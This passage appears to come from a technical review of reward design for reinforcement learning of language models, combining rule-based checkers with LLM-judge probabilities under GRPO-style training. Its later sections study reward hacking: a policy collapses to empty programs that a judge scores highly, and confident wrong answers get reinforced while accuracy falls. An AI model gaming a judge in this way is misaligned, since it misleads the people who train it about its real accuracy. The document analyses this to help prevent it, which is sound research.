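Making the weight very small therefore restores checker-only training in mixed groups, but not in groups where every response fails. There, the judge's scores alone determine the update at any positive weight. Such groups can be common. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter policy earned no reward at all on 45.6 per cent of the prompts in MATH, a collection of competition problems, and 82.9 per cent of those in the harder DAPO-MATH. After one pass through the training data, the figures were still 39.9 and 78.2 per cent.

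If the trainer subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the weight has its intended effect. At $w = 0.01$, the last response has an advantage of +0.004, compared with +0.75 for a lone correct answer. Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch also preserves the weight. But skipping the division can hurt training. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and one for the required format. Without the division, none of its test outputs had the correct format, compared with 76.3 per cent under standard GRPO (averages of five runs).

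### Applying the weight after normalisation

A trainer can also keep the division and apply the weight later. Shen and colleagues do this by using separate losses on separate data:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{checker}} + \mu\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{judge}} + \rho\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reranker}}, \qquad \lambda+\mu+\rho=1$$

The checker's loss applies to the labelled problems, and the other two apply to the unlabelled ones. The weights multiply the losses after the trainer computes the advantages, so they do not cancel. With $\lambda = 0.9$ and $\mu = 0.1$, the judge's loss has one ninth of the checker's weight. No response receives both rewards, so the judge cannot offset the checker's penalty for a wrong answer. But the judge also provides no training signal on labelled problems that the policy always gets wrong.

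GDPO (Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization), the method of Liu and colleagues, applies both rewards to the same responses. It computes a GRPO advantage from each reward separately and adds the results:

$$A_i = A_i^{\text{checker}} + w\,A_i^{\text{judge}}$$

GDPO then rescales these sums using their mean and standard deviation over the whole batch. If every response in a group fails, the checker's part is zero and the judge's part keeps its weight. With $w = 0.1$, the last of the four wrong responses above gets +0.17 before the batch rescaling, instead of +1.71. But GDPO still exaggerates small differences between judge probabilities, as GRPO does.

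In mixed groups, GDPO can give the judge more influence than a plain sum does. In the first example, the standard deviation is 0.29 for the judge probabilities and 0.43 for the checker's rewards, so normalising them separately enlarges the judge's part more. At a weight of 0.5, the advantages before the batch rescaling are +1.56, +0.28, −0.92 and −0.92. GDPO therefore reinforces the wrong response that the judge prefers, whereas the plain sum gives it an advantage of zero. GDPO penalises that response only when the weight is below 0.34.

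Liu and colleagues developed GDPO because GRPO discards distinctions between reward totals. Suppose two rewards can each be 0 or 1 and a group has two responses. If one response earns neither reward, GRPO gives the other the same advantage whether it earns one reward or both, while GDPO gives it twice as much for both. However, GDPO does not separate all responses with tied totals. The paper mentions three responses that score 1, 1, 0 on one reward and 0, 0, 1 on the other. With equal weights, the normalised values for the two rewards are opposites, so they still add up to zero for each response.

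Judge probabilities rarely tie, so another problem with the plain sum probably matters more here. Rewards that move in opposite directions can shrink the shared standard deviation and amplify noise, as *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) notes. Suppose two correct responses have judge probabilities of 0.05 and 0, and two wrong ones have 1 and 0.95. With a judge weight of 1, the totals are 1.05, 1.00, 1.00 and 0.95, and GRPO converts them to advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Under GDPO, all four advantages are within 0.06 of zero before the batch rescaling, so a group in which the judge's scores oppose the checker's hardly changes the policy.

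In the tool-calling experiment, GDPO raised the 1.5-billion-parameter policy's average accuracy from 30.2 per cent under GRPO to 32.8, and the share of outputs in the correct format from 76.3 to 80.7. For the 3-billion-parameter policy, the gains were 1.7 and 0.6 points. In mathematics, Liu and colleagues compared the two methods on five benchmarks with three policies. GDPO produced fewer overlong answers in all 15 comparisons and was more accurate in 10, less accurate in four and level in one. The largest difference in its favour was on AIME, where accuracy was 23.1 per cent under GRPO and 29.4 under GDPO, but this policy had scored 29.8 before training. All the rewards were rule-based, so these experiments do not test GDPO with a judge.

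### Gating

Gating grants the judge term only to responses that pass the checker:

$$r_i = c_i\,(1 + w\,p_i)$$

In the first example, the rewards become 1.15, 0, 0 and 0, and the wrong response that the judge prefers gets its full penalty of −0.58. If every response in a group fails, every reward is zero. This removes the cancellation problem in these groups, but the policy also learns nothing from them, and learning from such groups was one of the main reasons for adding a judge.

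The weight still cancels if every response passes. Each reward is then $1 + w\,p_i$, so subtracting the mean removes the 1 and dividing by the standard deviation removes $w$. Judge probabilities of 0.97, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.93 give advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41 at any positive weight. The last response is correct and its judge probability is only 0.04 below the first's, yet its penalty is more than twice that of a wrong answer in the first example.

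A correct response can also receive a below-average reward in a group that contains both correct and incorrect responses. Suppose six correct responses have judge probabilities of 0.9, a seventh correct one has 0.3, and an eighth response is wrong. With a weight of 0.5 on the judge term, the seventh receives a reward of 1.15 while the group mean is 1.23, so GRPO makes it slightly less likely.

Multiplying the two rewards is a harsher form of gating:

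$$r_i = c_i\,p_i$$

Suppose two correct responses have judge probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and two others are wrong. The product gives 0.9, 0.1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25, so GRPO makes the second correct response less likely. The gated sum with a weight of 0.5 gives the correct responses 1.45 and 1.05, both well above the mean of 0.625. A product makes sense if a response is worthless without both qualities, such as correctness and safety. It is a poor choice if the judge is only meant to refine the checker's verdict.

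### How well tested is gating?

Tam, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents*, recommend gating after analysing a failed training run. Their 4-billion-parameter policy writes a Python function and a schema, a structured description that another model uses to call the function. A rule checks whether the two match, an evaluator model tries the function on test questions, and a judge rates the code. The judge writes out its ratings, so the reward doesn't use its output distribution. The total reward is the sum of the three scores, with the judge's score weighted by 0.5.

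If the schema names a function that does not exist, the rule and the evaluator give zero, but the judge's score is only halved. A broken tool with a judge score of 0.4 would receive a reward of 0.2, and GRPO would reinforce it if the group's mean reward were below 0.2. Tam and colleagues call this a gradient leak. They advise setting the judge's score to zero whenever the rule gives zero, or using the judge only to break ties among responses that pass.

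The arithmetic is sound, but the leak occurs only when nearly every response in a group fails. The average reward on these tasks was between 1.4 and 2.1 during the run, while the judge could give a broken tool at most 0.5.

The evidence comes from only seven training steps. The share of responses that failed the structural check fell from 34.9 per cent to 2.6 per cent by the fifth step, then rose to 23.9 and 28.6 per cent. The paper says that such responses ended before the judge scored them. If so, they earned nothing from the judge, and the leak cannot have caused the rise. The paper's other explanation is that the judge favoured code split into several functions, and this style spread until responses no longer included the function named in the schema. But the responses that reinforced this style had passed the check, so a gate would not have changed their rewards.

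In the paper's main ablation experiments, removing the judge lowered accuracy on unseen tasks from 78.3 to 67.8 per cent, but none of these experiments compared a gated judge with an ungated one. The final system gates the judge's score only partly. A response without usable code and schema receives nothing, but one whose function and schema disagree still receives half the judge's score.

Liu and colleagues tested gating with their length reward instead of a judge. When only correct answers could earn the length reward, the 7-billion-parameter policy's accuracy on AIME rose from 50.2 to 53.3 per cent under GRPO and from 53.1 to 57.7 per cent under GDPO. The share of overlong answers also rose, from 2.1 to 29.2 per cent under GRPO and from 0.2 to 12.3 per cent under GDPO. On the other four benchmarks, gating never improved accuracy under GRPO, while under GDPO it raised accuracy on two, left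 it unchanged on one and lowered it slightly on the other. Gating therefore shifted the priority towards correctness, but the gain in accuracy depended on the normalisation method.

### Using the judge as a tiebreaker

A tiebreaker uses the second reward only where the checker's rewards are equal. VeriGate, the method of Agrawal and colleagues, does so only for groups in which every response fails:

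$$A_i = \begin{cases}\text{the checker's GRPO advantage} & \text{if some responses pass and some fail}\\ \text{the advantage from the second reward} & \text{if all fail}\\ 0 & \text{if all pass}\end{cases}$$

Despite its name, VeriGate does almost the reverse of the gating described above, since it gives the second reward, which comes from a process reward model, only to failed responses. As *Grad2Reward* does for tokens, it credits each step with the sum of its own score and all later ones, so scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 become 1.9, 1.0 and 0.2. It then normalises these sums over the group. With positive scores, this again favours early steps and can also favour long responses. The runs of Gadetsky and colleagues had the opposite incentive, towards short responses, because the lowest step score set the reward, and the policy learned to stop after one step.

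The paper proves that these advantages, like GRPO's, do not change when every sum in a group is multiplied by the same positive number or shifted by the same amount. It presents this as protection against judge hacking, because a style that raises every score equally brings no benefit. It also means that the trainer cannot limit the process reward model's influence by scaling down its scores, and would have to scale the advantages instead.

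Agrawal and colleagues report relative gains on six mathematical benchmarks that average about 20 per cent for a 1.5-billion-parameter policy and 12 per cent for a 7-billion-parameter one. Mean accuracy rose from 24.8 to 27.8 per cent for the smaller policy and from 42.0 to 43.6 per cent for the larger. The larger policy's biggest relative gain, on AIME, came from solving one more problem out of 30. Dr. GRPO, which drops the division by the standard deviation and needs no second reward, reached 26.6 per cent with the smaller policy.

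Applying the process rewards to every group reduced the smaller policy's mean accuracy to 21.7 per cent. But this version also dropped the checker, so it does not show how a weighted sum would have performed. In another experiment, the checker's reward was added to the score of every step, and raising its weight did not consistently help. This experiment is also a poor test of a weighted sum, because the method sums over steps, so a correct response receives more of the checker's reward if it has more steps.

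A policy can evidently learn from groups without a correct answer if the second reward is good enough, and gating gives up that benefit. Agrawal and colleagues selected 2,969 MATH problems on which every response had failed after one pass of training, and trained the smaller policy only on these. Mean accuracy on the six benchmarks was 24.7 per cent with VeriGate and 14.9 per cent with the checker alone.

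### Scores within each checker outcome

HERO (Hybrid Ensemble Reward Optimization), which Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, developed at Meta, grades both correct and wrong responses but keeps them in separate ranges. It uses the score $s_i$ of a trained reward model, and a judge probability could take its place. Among the responses with the same checker outcome, HERO rescales the scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1:

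$$u_i=\frac{s_i-\min s}{\max s-\min s+\epsilon}, \qquad r_i=\begin{cases}-\alpha+2\alpha\,u_i & \text{if } c_i=0\\ 1-\beta+2\beta\,u_i & \text{if } c_i=1\end{cases}$$

With $\alpha = \beta = 0.05$, the rewards in the first example are 0.95, 0.05, −0.05 and −0.05. The only correct response ranks both lowest and highest among correct responses, and the formula places it at the bottom of their reward range. The advantages are +1.72, −0.42, −0.65 and −0.65, so the wrong response that the judge prefers still receives most of its penalty.

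The table gives accuracy in per cent for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy. Each cell shows the average over four test sets that are easy to mark with a rule, then the average over two that are not. Each training set contained 2,000 problems.

| Training problems | Reward model only | Checker only | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to verify | 56.4 / 54.6 | 58.3 / 57.1 | 62.0 / 66.3 |
| Hard to verify | 55.1 / 53.7 | 47.4 / 54.2 | 56.8 / 56.5 |
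| Both | 55.1 / 54.0 | 56.1 / 58.9 | 58.8 / 64.1 |

HERO also had the highest average in all six comparisons with an 8-billion-parameter policy from another family. A plain weighted sum did much worse, scoring 55.9 to 58.7 per cent on the easily marked test sets depending on the weight, about the same as the checker alone. But the reward model's scores can exceed 1, and in some runs their average rose above 40. If Tao and colleagues added the raw scores, these would have far outweighed the checker's reward. The result is therefore weak evidence against a weighted sum that uses a judge's probability, which cannot exceed 1.

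When every response in a group fails, $\alpha$ cancels under the standard GRPO formula, just as the weight does in a plain sum. HERO also multiplies all rewards for a prompt by a common factor, which is larger when the reward model's scores vary more. This factor should cancel too, but Tao and colleagues credit it with raising accuracy from 69.4 to 73.2 per cent on 250 hard-to-verify problems. Either their implementation applies the factor after normalisation, or the difference is chance, which is possible with only 250 answers.

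In another of their experiments, grading only the wrong responses led to 61.4 per cent accuracy on easily marked problems and 68.4 per cent on hard ones, while the alternative, apparently grading only the correct responses, led to 59.4 and 62.2 per cent. Gating would therefore discard the more useful half of the signal. Grading the wrong responses may help more because rule-based checkers reject many correct answers, so a response that fails such a checker may well deserve a high score. Among 750 responses to hard-to-verify problems, the three rule-based checkers recognised only 10 to 68 per cent of the correct ones.

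### A floor for one reward

With GDPO, a high score on one reward can make up for a low score on another. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), which trains caregiver agents, objects to this because a conversation that breaks a safety rule but scores 8 for reaching its goal could have a higher advantage than a safe one that scores 5.

A constraint sets a minimum instead. For example, the trainer can maximise the average judge probability while requiring the checker's average reward to be at least $b$. A standard method uses a multiplier $\lambda$ and adjusts it after every update:

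$$r_i = p_i + \lambda\,c_i, \qquad \lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(b-\bar c)\big)$$

Here $\bar c$ is the checker's average reward over the batch and $\eta$ sets the speed of adjustment. If the policy gets 50 per cent right and the floor is 60 per cent, $\lambda$ rises, giving correctness more weight, until accuracy reaches the floor. Under GRPO, this is a weighted sum whose weight, $w = 1/\lambda$, changes during training. One can also reverse the roles by setting a floor on a judge's safety score and maximising the checker's reward.

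If every response in a group fails, $\lambda\,c_i$ is zero for all of them, so the multiplier has no effect and the judge alone determines the ranking. A floor on an average still allows individual violations, so gating on safety is better where a single violation is unacceptable. Gating stops an unsafe response from receiving the other reward.

### Potential-based shaping

None of these rules guarantees that the policy with the highest total reward is also the best one under the primary reward. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of additional reward that does. It assigns a potential $\Phi(s)$ to every state $s$ and pays the change in potential for each move from $s$ to the next state $s'$:

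$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Ng, Harada and Russell proved that adding $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the primary reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged for every primary reward, and that adding a term of any other form changes it for some tasks. Here $\Phi$ is a function of the state, and $s$ and $s'$ are the states before and after an action. The discount factor $\gamma$ reduces the value of later rewards and is usually 1 in the training of language models.

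With $\gamma = 1$, the shaping rewards over a whole response add up to $\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the prompt and $s_T$ is the finished response. The guarantee holds only if the final potential $\Phi(s_T)$ is the same for every response, normally zero. The total is then $-\Phi(s_0)$ for every response to the prompt, so it cannot favour one over another. A judge score added only to the finished response contributes $w\,p_i$, which differs between responses. It would fit the formula only if the final potential were $w\,p_i$, but then the final potential would not be the same for every response.

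A trainer could meet the condition by having the judge score the response after every step. Suppose the potential is 0.5 at the prompt, 0.6 after one step and 0.9 after two, and returns to zero at the end. The judge's rewards are then +0.1, +0.3 and −0.9, which add up to −0.5. Every response to the same prompt gets this total, so if GRPO uses only the total for each response, subtracting the group's mean removes it and the judge has no effect. If the trainer instead credits each step with all the rewards that follow it, the judge's rewards from a state $s$ onwards add up to $-\Phi(s)$. This sum depends only on what the policy had already written, so it acts as a baseline, like PPO's value model. A baseline can make the updates less noisy but does not change their average direction.

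Potential-based shaping therefore cannot solve the problem of groups in which every response fails. A judge term that still ranks failed responses when averaged over many updates has to change the training objective. It need not change which response is best, because in a weighted sum with $w < 1$ the response with the highest possible reward is still a correct one, if any exists. But a policy that cannot solve every problem may have to trade accuracy against the judge's approval. At a weight of 0.5, a policy that is right 60 per cent of the time with an average judge probability of 0.3 gets an average reward of 0.75, while one that is right 50 per cent of the time with an average judge probability of 0.9 gets 0.95.

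## What has been gained by adding a judge probability to a verifiable reward?

Shen and colleagues trained a policy with 125 million parameters using a checker, and it solved 30.5 per cent of GSM8K's test problems. It solved 35.1 per cent when a judge also scored its responses to extra questions, for which the trainers used no answers. Almost all of this gain disappeared when both rewards covered the same questions, so the judge seems to have helped mainly by making more questions usable for training. In another experiment, where the two rewards were added together for each response, the judge improved the ratings of the policy's explanations but left its accuracy about the same.

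### Two rewards on separate questions

Shen and colleagues trained four policies: Galactica 125M, Galactica 6.7B, CodeGen 350M, and, for competition problems, Qwen3-0.6B. Qwen3-8B judged the school mathematics, and Qwen3.5-9B judged the competition problems.

For school mathematics, the policy completes a Python function that opens with the problem in a comment. The checker runs the program and returns 1 for the right answer, 0.1 for a wrong answer from a program that runs, and 0 for a program that fails. The judge reads the code without running it and answers Yes or No. The judge reward is the one-token probability of Yes, renormalised as described earlier, with values below 0.35 set to zero. For competition problems, a temperature of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.1 together remove the reward when the original judge probability is below 0.25.

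On a sample of GSM8K solutions, Qwen3-8B took 49 seconds to produce judge probabilities, compared with 152 seconds to apply a rubric and 360 seconds to write ratings.

Most runs with both rewards gave equal weight to the checker's loss on labelled questions and the judge's loss on unlabelled ones. No response received both rewards, so these experiments don't test weighted sums or gates. They mostly used PPO, whose value model also lets a policy learn from a question even when every response to it earns the same reward.

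### The gain from extra questions

The extra questions came from GSM8K-aug, the machine-generated extension of GSM8K. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of the 125-million-parameter policy. GSM-Plus and GSM-Symbolic contain altered GSM8K problems, and SVAMP is a separate collection.

| Rewards and questions | GSM8K | GSM-Plus | GSM-Symbolic | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 21.8 | 12.5 | 20.2 | 29.5 |
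| Checker on GSM8K | 30.5 | 18.4 | 31.0 | 31.3 |
| Checker and judge, both on GSM8K | 30.6 | 19.0 | 28.3 | 35.9 |
| Judge on extra questions | 33.1 | 21.3 | 30.4 | 44.7 |
| Checker on GSM8K, judge on extra questions | 35.1 | 22.1 | 34.1 | 40.7 |
| The same, plus a reranker on extra questions | 40.1 | 25.3 | 37.5 | 42.6 |
| Judge and reranker on extra questions | 40.7 | 25.3 | 37.7 | 50.7 |
| Checker on extra questions, with their stored answers | 36.0 | 26.6 | 37.2 | 51.0 |

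Adding the judge on extra questions raised GSM8K accuracy by 4.6 points, or 61 of the 1,319 test problems. Accuracy also rose on the other three tests. With GRPO in place of PPO, the same change raised GSM8K accuracy from 30.3 to 37.3 per cent. Under PPO, CodeGen's accuracy rose from 26.9 to 31.0 per cent. Shen and colleagues report one result per setting, so the size of each gain is uncertain. But the 4.6-point gain is about two and a half times the standard error of the difference between two independent results on a test of this length, and accuracy rose in all three comparisons.

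### The same questions for both rewards

In the comparison above, the run with a judge also had far more questions. To separate the two effects, Shen and colleagues trained the 125-million-parameter policy with both rewards on the original GSM8K questions. Its accuracy was 30.63 per cent, compared with 30.48 per cent with the checker alone, a difference of two test problems.

Two more pairs of runs also showed little or no gain from adding the judge on the same questions. CodeGen reached 27.5 per cent on GSM8K with both rewards and 26.9 per cent with the checker alone. When SVAMP supplied the training problems, the smaller policy reached 40.1 per cent on SVAMP's test with or without the judge. Extra questions again raised accuracy there, to between 44.3 and 47.0 per cent depending on the rewards used.

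The judge did change how the GSM8K policies performed on other tests. With both rewards on the same questions, the 125-million-parameter policy gained 4.6 points on SVAMP and 0.6 on GSM-Plus but lost 2.6 on GSM-Symbolic. It gained 1.2 points on a harder version of GSM-Symbolic that adds a clause to each problem. CodeGen gained 3.9 points on SVAMP and lost 1.4 on the harder version. SVAMP is the only test on which both policies had a sizeable gain.

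Much of the improvement on GSM8K therefore came from the extra questions. A GSM8K run with this policy lasted 100,000 updates with batches of 24, enough for the checker-only run to go through its 7,356 labelled problems more than a hundred times. The policy probably learned more from new questions than from further attempts at the old ones, which may explain why the extra questions helped so much.

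### How well did the judge replace answers?

GSM8K-aug has stored answers for the extra questions, so the judge can be compared directly with a checker. With a checker scoring the extra questions too, the 125-million-parameter policy reached 36.0 per cent on GSM8K, compared with 30.5 per cent when trained with the checker on the original questions alone. Combining the checker with the judge achieved 84 per cent of that improvement, but only about half of the corresponding improvement on GSM-Plus, GSM-Symbolic and SVAMP. Some stored answers are wrong, so a checker with perfect labels might have done better.

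In the revised version of their study, Shen and colleagues also tried having the judge, Qwen3-8B, answer the extra questions and then checking the policy's responses against its answers. Only 49 per cent of the judge's answers matched the stored ones, and the policy reached 28.9 per cent on GSM8K, less than when it was trained on the original questions alone. The judge was evidently more useful for evaluating solutions than for supplying quick answers, but it had to give these answers without writing out any reasoning. Labels from a judge that reasoned first would have taken more computation and been a stronger alternative. On SVAMP, even the policy trained on the quick answers did better than the one trained with checker and judge, at 44.6 against 40.7 per cent.

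Much of the benefit came from a small share of the extra questions. With the checker, judge and reranker used together, accuracy on GSM8K was 36.5 per cent with 5 per cent of the extra questions (about 19,000), 38.4 per cent with a quarter of them, and 40.1 per cent with all of them.

Using GSM-Plus as the source of unlabelled questions gave even better results with only 9,233 questions. The 125-million-parameter policy reached 41.7 per cent on GSM8K with the checker and judge, and 44.7 per cent when the reranker was added. Shen and colleagues attribute this to the quality and difficulty of the questions. But GSM-Plus consists of eight variations on each of GSM8K's 1,319 test problems. The policy was therefore trained on close variants of the test problems, though without their answers, so these two figures are a poor guide to performance on new problems.

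### The reranker's share

The reranker contributed more to the 40.1 per cent than the prompted judge did. It is a 6.7-billion-parameter classifier that earlier researchers trained on GSM8K solutions, and its reward is the probability it assigns to a solution being correct. A policy trained with the checker on GSM8K and the reranker on extra questions, but no judge, reached 39.3 per cent. Adding the judge to that setup therefore gained only 0.8 points, while adding the reranker to the checker and judge gained 5.0.

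On the extra questions, accuracy was about 33 per cent with either the judge or the reranker alone, and 40.7 per cent with both. Their errors may differ enough that a bad solution rarely gets high scores from both. Adding the checker did not improve accuracy further, leaving it at 40.1 per cent. This does not show that labels are unnecessary, because the reranker had already learned from labelled GSM8K solutions.

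The reranker's benefit also varied between policies. Adding it raised CodeGen's accuracy on GSM8K only from 31.0 to 31.3 per cent. When SVAMP was the labelled set, CodeGen's accuracy was 41.4 per cent with the checker, 41.8 with a judge on extra questions, and 46.6 with the reranker as well.

### A larger policy and harder problems

For the 6.7-billion-parameter policy, Shen and colleagues started from a published checkpoint already trained with reinforcement learning. After 15,000 further updates, its GSM8K accuracy was 69.1 per cent with the checker alone and 70.4 per cent with the checker and judge, a difference of 18 test problems that could be due to chance. With a majority vote over 100 responses to each problem, the accuracies were 71.7 and 72.0 per cent. The clearest gain from adding the judge was again on SVAMP, from 69.4 to 74.2 per cent, while accuracy on GSM-Symbolic with one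 added clause fell from 54.8 to 53.3 per cent. The judge was only slightly larger than the policy, so the result gives some support to training with a judge of similar size, though the gain on GSM8K was small.

The competition experiments used GRPO with groups of seven responses. Here the weights set how often the trainer drew labelled or unlabelled questions, so GRPO's normalisation could not cancel them. The table gives Qwen3-0.6B's percentage accuracy on three years of AIME problems, averaged over 32 responses per problem.

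| Checker's weight | Judge's weight | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 16.7 | 20.7 | 15.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 11.3 | 16.9 | 11.9 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 15.4 | 19.1 | 14.9 |

The mixture that mostly used the judge did best in all three years, but the one that mostly used the checker was close behind, and the even mixture was clearly worse. There is no obvious reason for the even mixture to be worse than both of the others. Each figure is based on 960 responses, so the standard error from sampling responses is only about one percentage point. Variation between training runs is a likelier explanation, but its size can't be estimated from one reported result per weighting.

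Each test also has only 30 problems, so a policy gains 3.3 points by going from always failing one problem to always solving it. The 2024 scores need extra caution because one of the two training collections covers AIME problems from 1983 to 2024 and may include some of the test problems. These results compare the mixtures only with each other and do not establish a best weight.

### Collapse without the checker

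When the judge's probability was its only reward, CodeGen collapsed on GSM8K's questions and on the extra ones, as it had in the SVAMP experiments. It stopped writing programs. For a question about a 76-dollar pack of DVDs with a 25-dollar discount, it wrote nothing after the opening of the function and the problem statement. In other cases it returned a number without any calculation. The judge gave such responses much higher rewards than it gave to an incorrect solution with reasonable code. Shen and colleagues found that training went from normal to failing quickly.

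The 125-million-parameter Galactica policy did not collapse and reached 33.1 per cent on GSM8K even without a checker, so a policy does not always learn to write empty programs when the judge rewards them. The two policies differ in architecture and prior training as well as size, and the experiments do not show which difference mattered.

The checker usually kept CodeGen from collapsing because an empty program cannot give the right answer. A policy that stops writing code loses reward on every labelled question it could previously solve. This loss may be too small to prevent a collapse. Suppose a policy that writes real programs earns an average of 0.34 from the checker and 0.50 from the judge, while empty programs would earn 0 and 0.90. With equal weights, the average reward would rise from 0.42 to 0.45 if the policy stopped writing programs. The checker protects a more accurate policy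 better because that policy would lose more reward by collapsing.

Shen and colleagues report that the policy sometimes kept exploiting the judge on unlabelled questions while still performing reasonably on labelled ones, which could slow training drastically or end in collapse. When they trained CodeGen with the checker on GSM8K and the judge on GSM-Plus, they therefore added an instruction to the problem statement asking for full reasoning before the result, and set the judge's reward to zero for any program of fewer than four lines. With both changes, CodeGen reached 35.6 per cent on GSM8K.

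The patches were unreliable. In some runs, the policy received only zeros from the judge and still collapsed. In runs where the policy had not been exploiting the judge, the patches reduced accuracy. A minimum line count provides no signal for improvement when all of a policy's programs are too short, because a nearly complete program earns the same zero as an empty one. It also rejects good short programs, such as a single line that returns 76 − 25. It addresses only the form the exploit took, and a policy could satisfy it with four useless lines.

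### Both rewards for the same response

*Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines a checker's reward with a judge's output distribution on the same response. The policy, Qwen3-4B, reads a document, explains its reasoning and chooses a label. Its three tasks are predicting from peer reviews whether a conference accepted a paper, predicting from a discharge summary whether a patient will be readmitted to hospital, and deciding whether a contract supports or contradicts a statement.

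The checker gives a reward of +1 for the correct label and −1 for a wrong one. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, rates how faithful the explanation is to the document on a scale from 1 to 5, and the second reward is the expected rating under the judge's output distribution. Training normalises the two rewards separately within each group of eight responses, as in GDPO, and then adds them with a weight of 0.2 on the judge's reward.

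Before the judge scores anything, the method discards groups in which every label is correct or every label is wrong. Otherwise, differences in the judge's ratings would keep such groups in training, a side effect that *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) also describes. The filter also halves the amount of judging, although a run of 260 updates still needed 33,280 judge calls. But the filter prevents the judge from helping with documents that the policy always gets wrong.

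Because the judge's rating has a low weight, the checker's labels still mostly determine which responses get a positive advantage in the remaining groups. If four of a group's eight responses are labeled correct, no rating can give a wrong response a positive advantage. If only one is labeled correct, a wrong response needs a rating about 1.9 standard deviations above the group's mean to get one.

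A second judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, then rated the test explanations on how well they tied the conclusion to evidence that the policy had not seen. For peer reviews, the average rating rose from 3.44 with the checker alone to 3.72 with both rewards. For hospital readmission, it rose from 4.31 to 4.33. On both tasks, the policies' macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives every label equal weight, was similar with and without the judge reward. The rating also rose for contracts, but the run with the judge reward started from a differently trained policy, so the increase can't be attributed to the judge reward alone.

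Zhou and colleagues used one seed, and a higher rating from a second language model is weaker evidence of better reasoning than a human assessment would be. But the final ratings came from a different model than the training judge, and it was asked a different question, so it is less likely that the policy merely learned the training judge's preferences. Zhou and colleagues kept the checker's reward as their default because it needs no judge calls during training.

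Other experiments have added a second score to the same response. Tam and colleagues used a judge's written ratings, and Tao and colleagues' method, HERO, used a trained reward model. Neither computed the score from a judge's distribution over verdicts.

The rule used in HERO's training made many errors that the reward model could correct. It recognised 38.6 per cent of the correct responses among the 750 to hard-to-verify problems mentioned earlier. The reward model recognised 91.7 per cent at its most lenient threshold, but also accepted 46.4 per cent of the wrong responses. A second score has less to correct on GSM8K, where the answers are single numbers that a rule can easily compare.

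Adding a poorly scaled second score can also make a policy worse than training with the checker alone. *CRoS* (2026) adds a score based on how a frozen model's log-probabilities change when the steps of the policy's reasoning are scrambled. Average accuracy on problems unlike the training data was 38.0 per cent with the outcome reward alone and 34.5 per cent with the raw score added at a weight of 1. Replacing the raw scores with their ranks within each group raised accuracy to 39.8 per cent. Ranking also raised accuracy by 3.8 points with an older score of the same kind, though it was still lower than with the outcome reward alone. The raw differences vary in size from question to question, so the same weight can make the score negligible for one question and dominant for another. Log-odds from a judge could cause the same problem because, unlike probabilities, they have no upper limit.

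## How does a policy learn to exploit the judge?

A policy samples many responses, the judge rates some of the wrong ones highly, and the update makes those more likely. This doesn't require planning or any knowledge of the judge.

Suppose the judge alone scores eight responses to one problem. Three are correct and get a judge probability of 0.80. Four are plainly wrong and get 0.40. The last is also wrong, but its prose is tidy and confident, and it gets 0.90. The mean is 0.61 and the standard deviation is 0.21, so GRPO computes advantages of +0.87 for the correct responses, −0.99 for the plainly wrong ones and +1.34 for the confident wrong one. The policy uses the same parameters for every problem, so the style that earned the highest advantage becomes more likely on other problems too.

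Reward and accuracy can both rise at first, because correct responses and polished mistakes both replace plainly wrong ones. Once only those two kinds remain, GRPO makes the correct responses less likely. In a group with four correct responses scored 0.80 and four polished mistakes scored 0.90, the advantages are −1 and +1 respectively. If the policy ends up writing only polished mistakes, the judge's average reward will have risen from 0.61 to 0.85 and then 0.90, while accuracy will have risen from 38 to 50 per cent and then fallen to 0.

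### Feedback from the policy's own samples

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, describe this process using $p$, the share of responses that the verifier accepts, and $q$, the share of accepted responses that are wrong. They assume that the verifier never rejects a correct response, so accuracy is $p(1-q)$. Training on the verifier's reward raises $p$ but does not limit $q$. If $p$ rises from 0.70 to 0.90 while $q$ rises from 0.3 to 0.5, the reward improves but accuracy falls from 0.49 to 0.45.

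For an idealised policy that follows the exact gradient in continuous time, they derive how the log-odds of $q$ change:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{q}{1-q} = p(1-p)\Big[(s_H-s_G)^\top(s_G-s_N) + q\,\lVert s_H-s_G\rVert^2\Big]$$

Here $s_G$, $s_H$ and $s_N$ are the directions in parameter space that make correct responses, accepted errors and rejected responses more likely. The first term can have either sign. It is positive if the changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones also favour accepted errors over correct responses. The second term is never negative, and it grows with $q$ if the directions are held fixed. As the policy writes more accepted errors, more of its reward comes from them, and training pushes harder towards them.

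In simulations with small artificial policies, the course of accuracy during training depended heavily on the share of accepted responses that were wrong at the start. When that share was 10 per cent, accuracy rose throughout. At 30 per cent it rose and then fell, and at 50 per cent it fell from the beginning.

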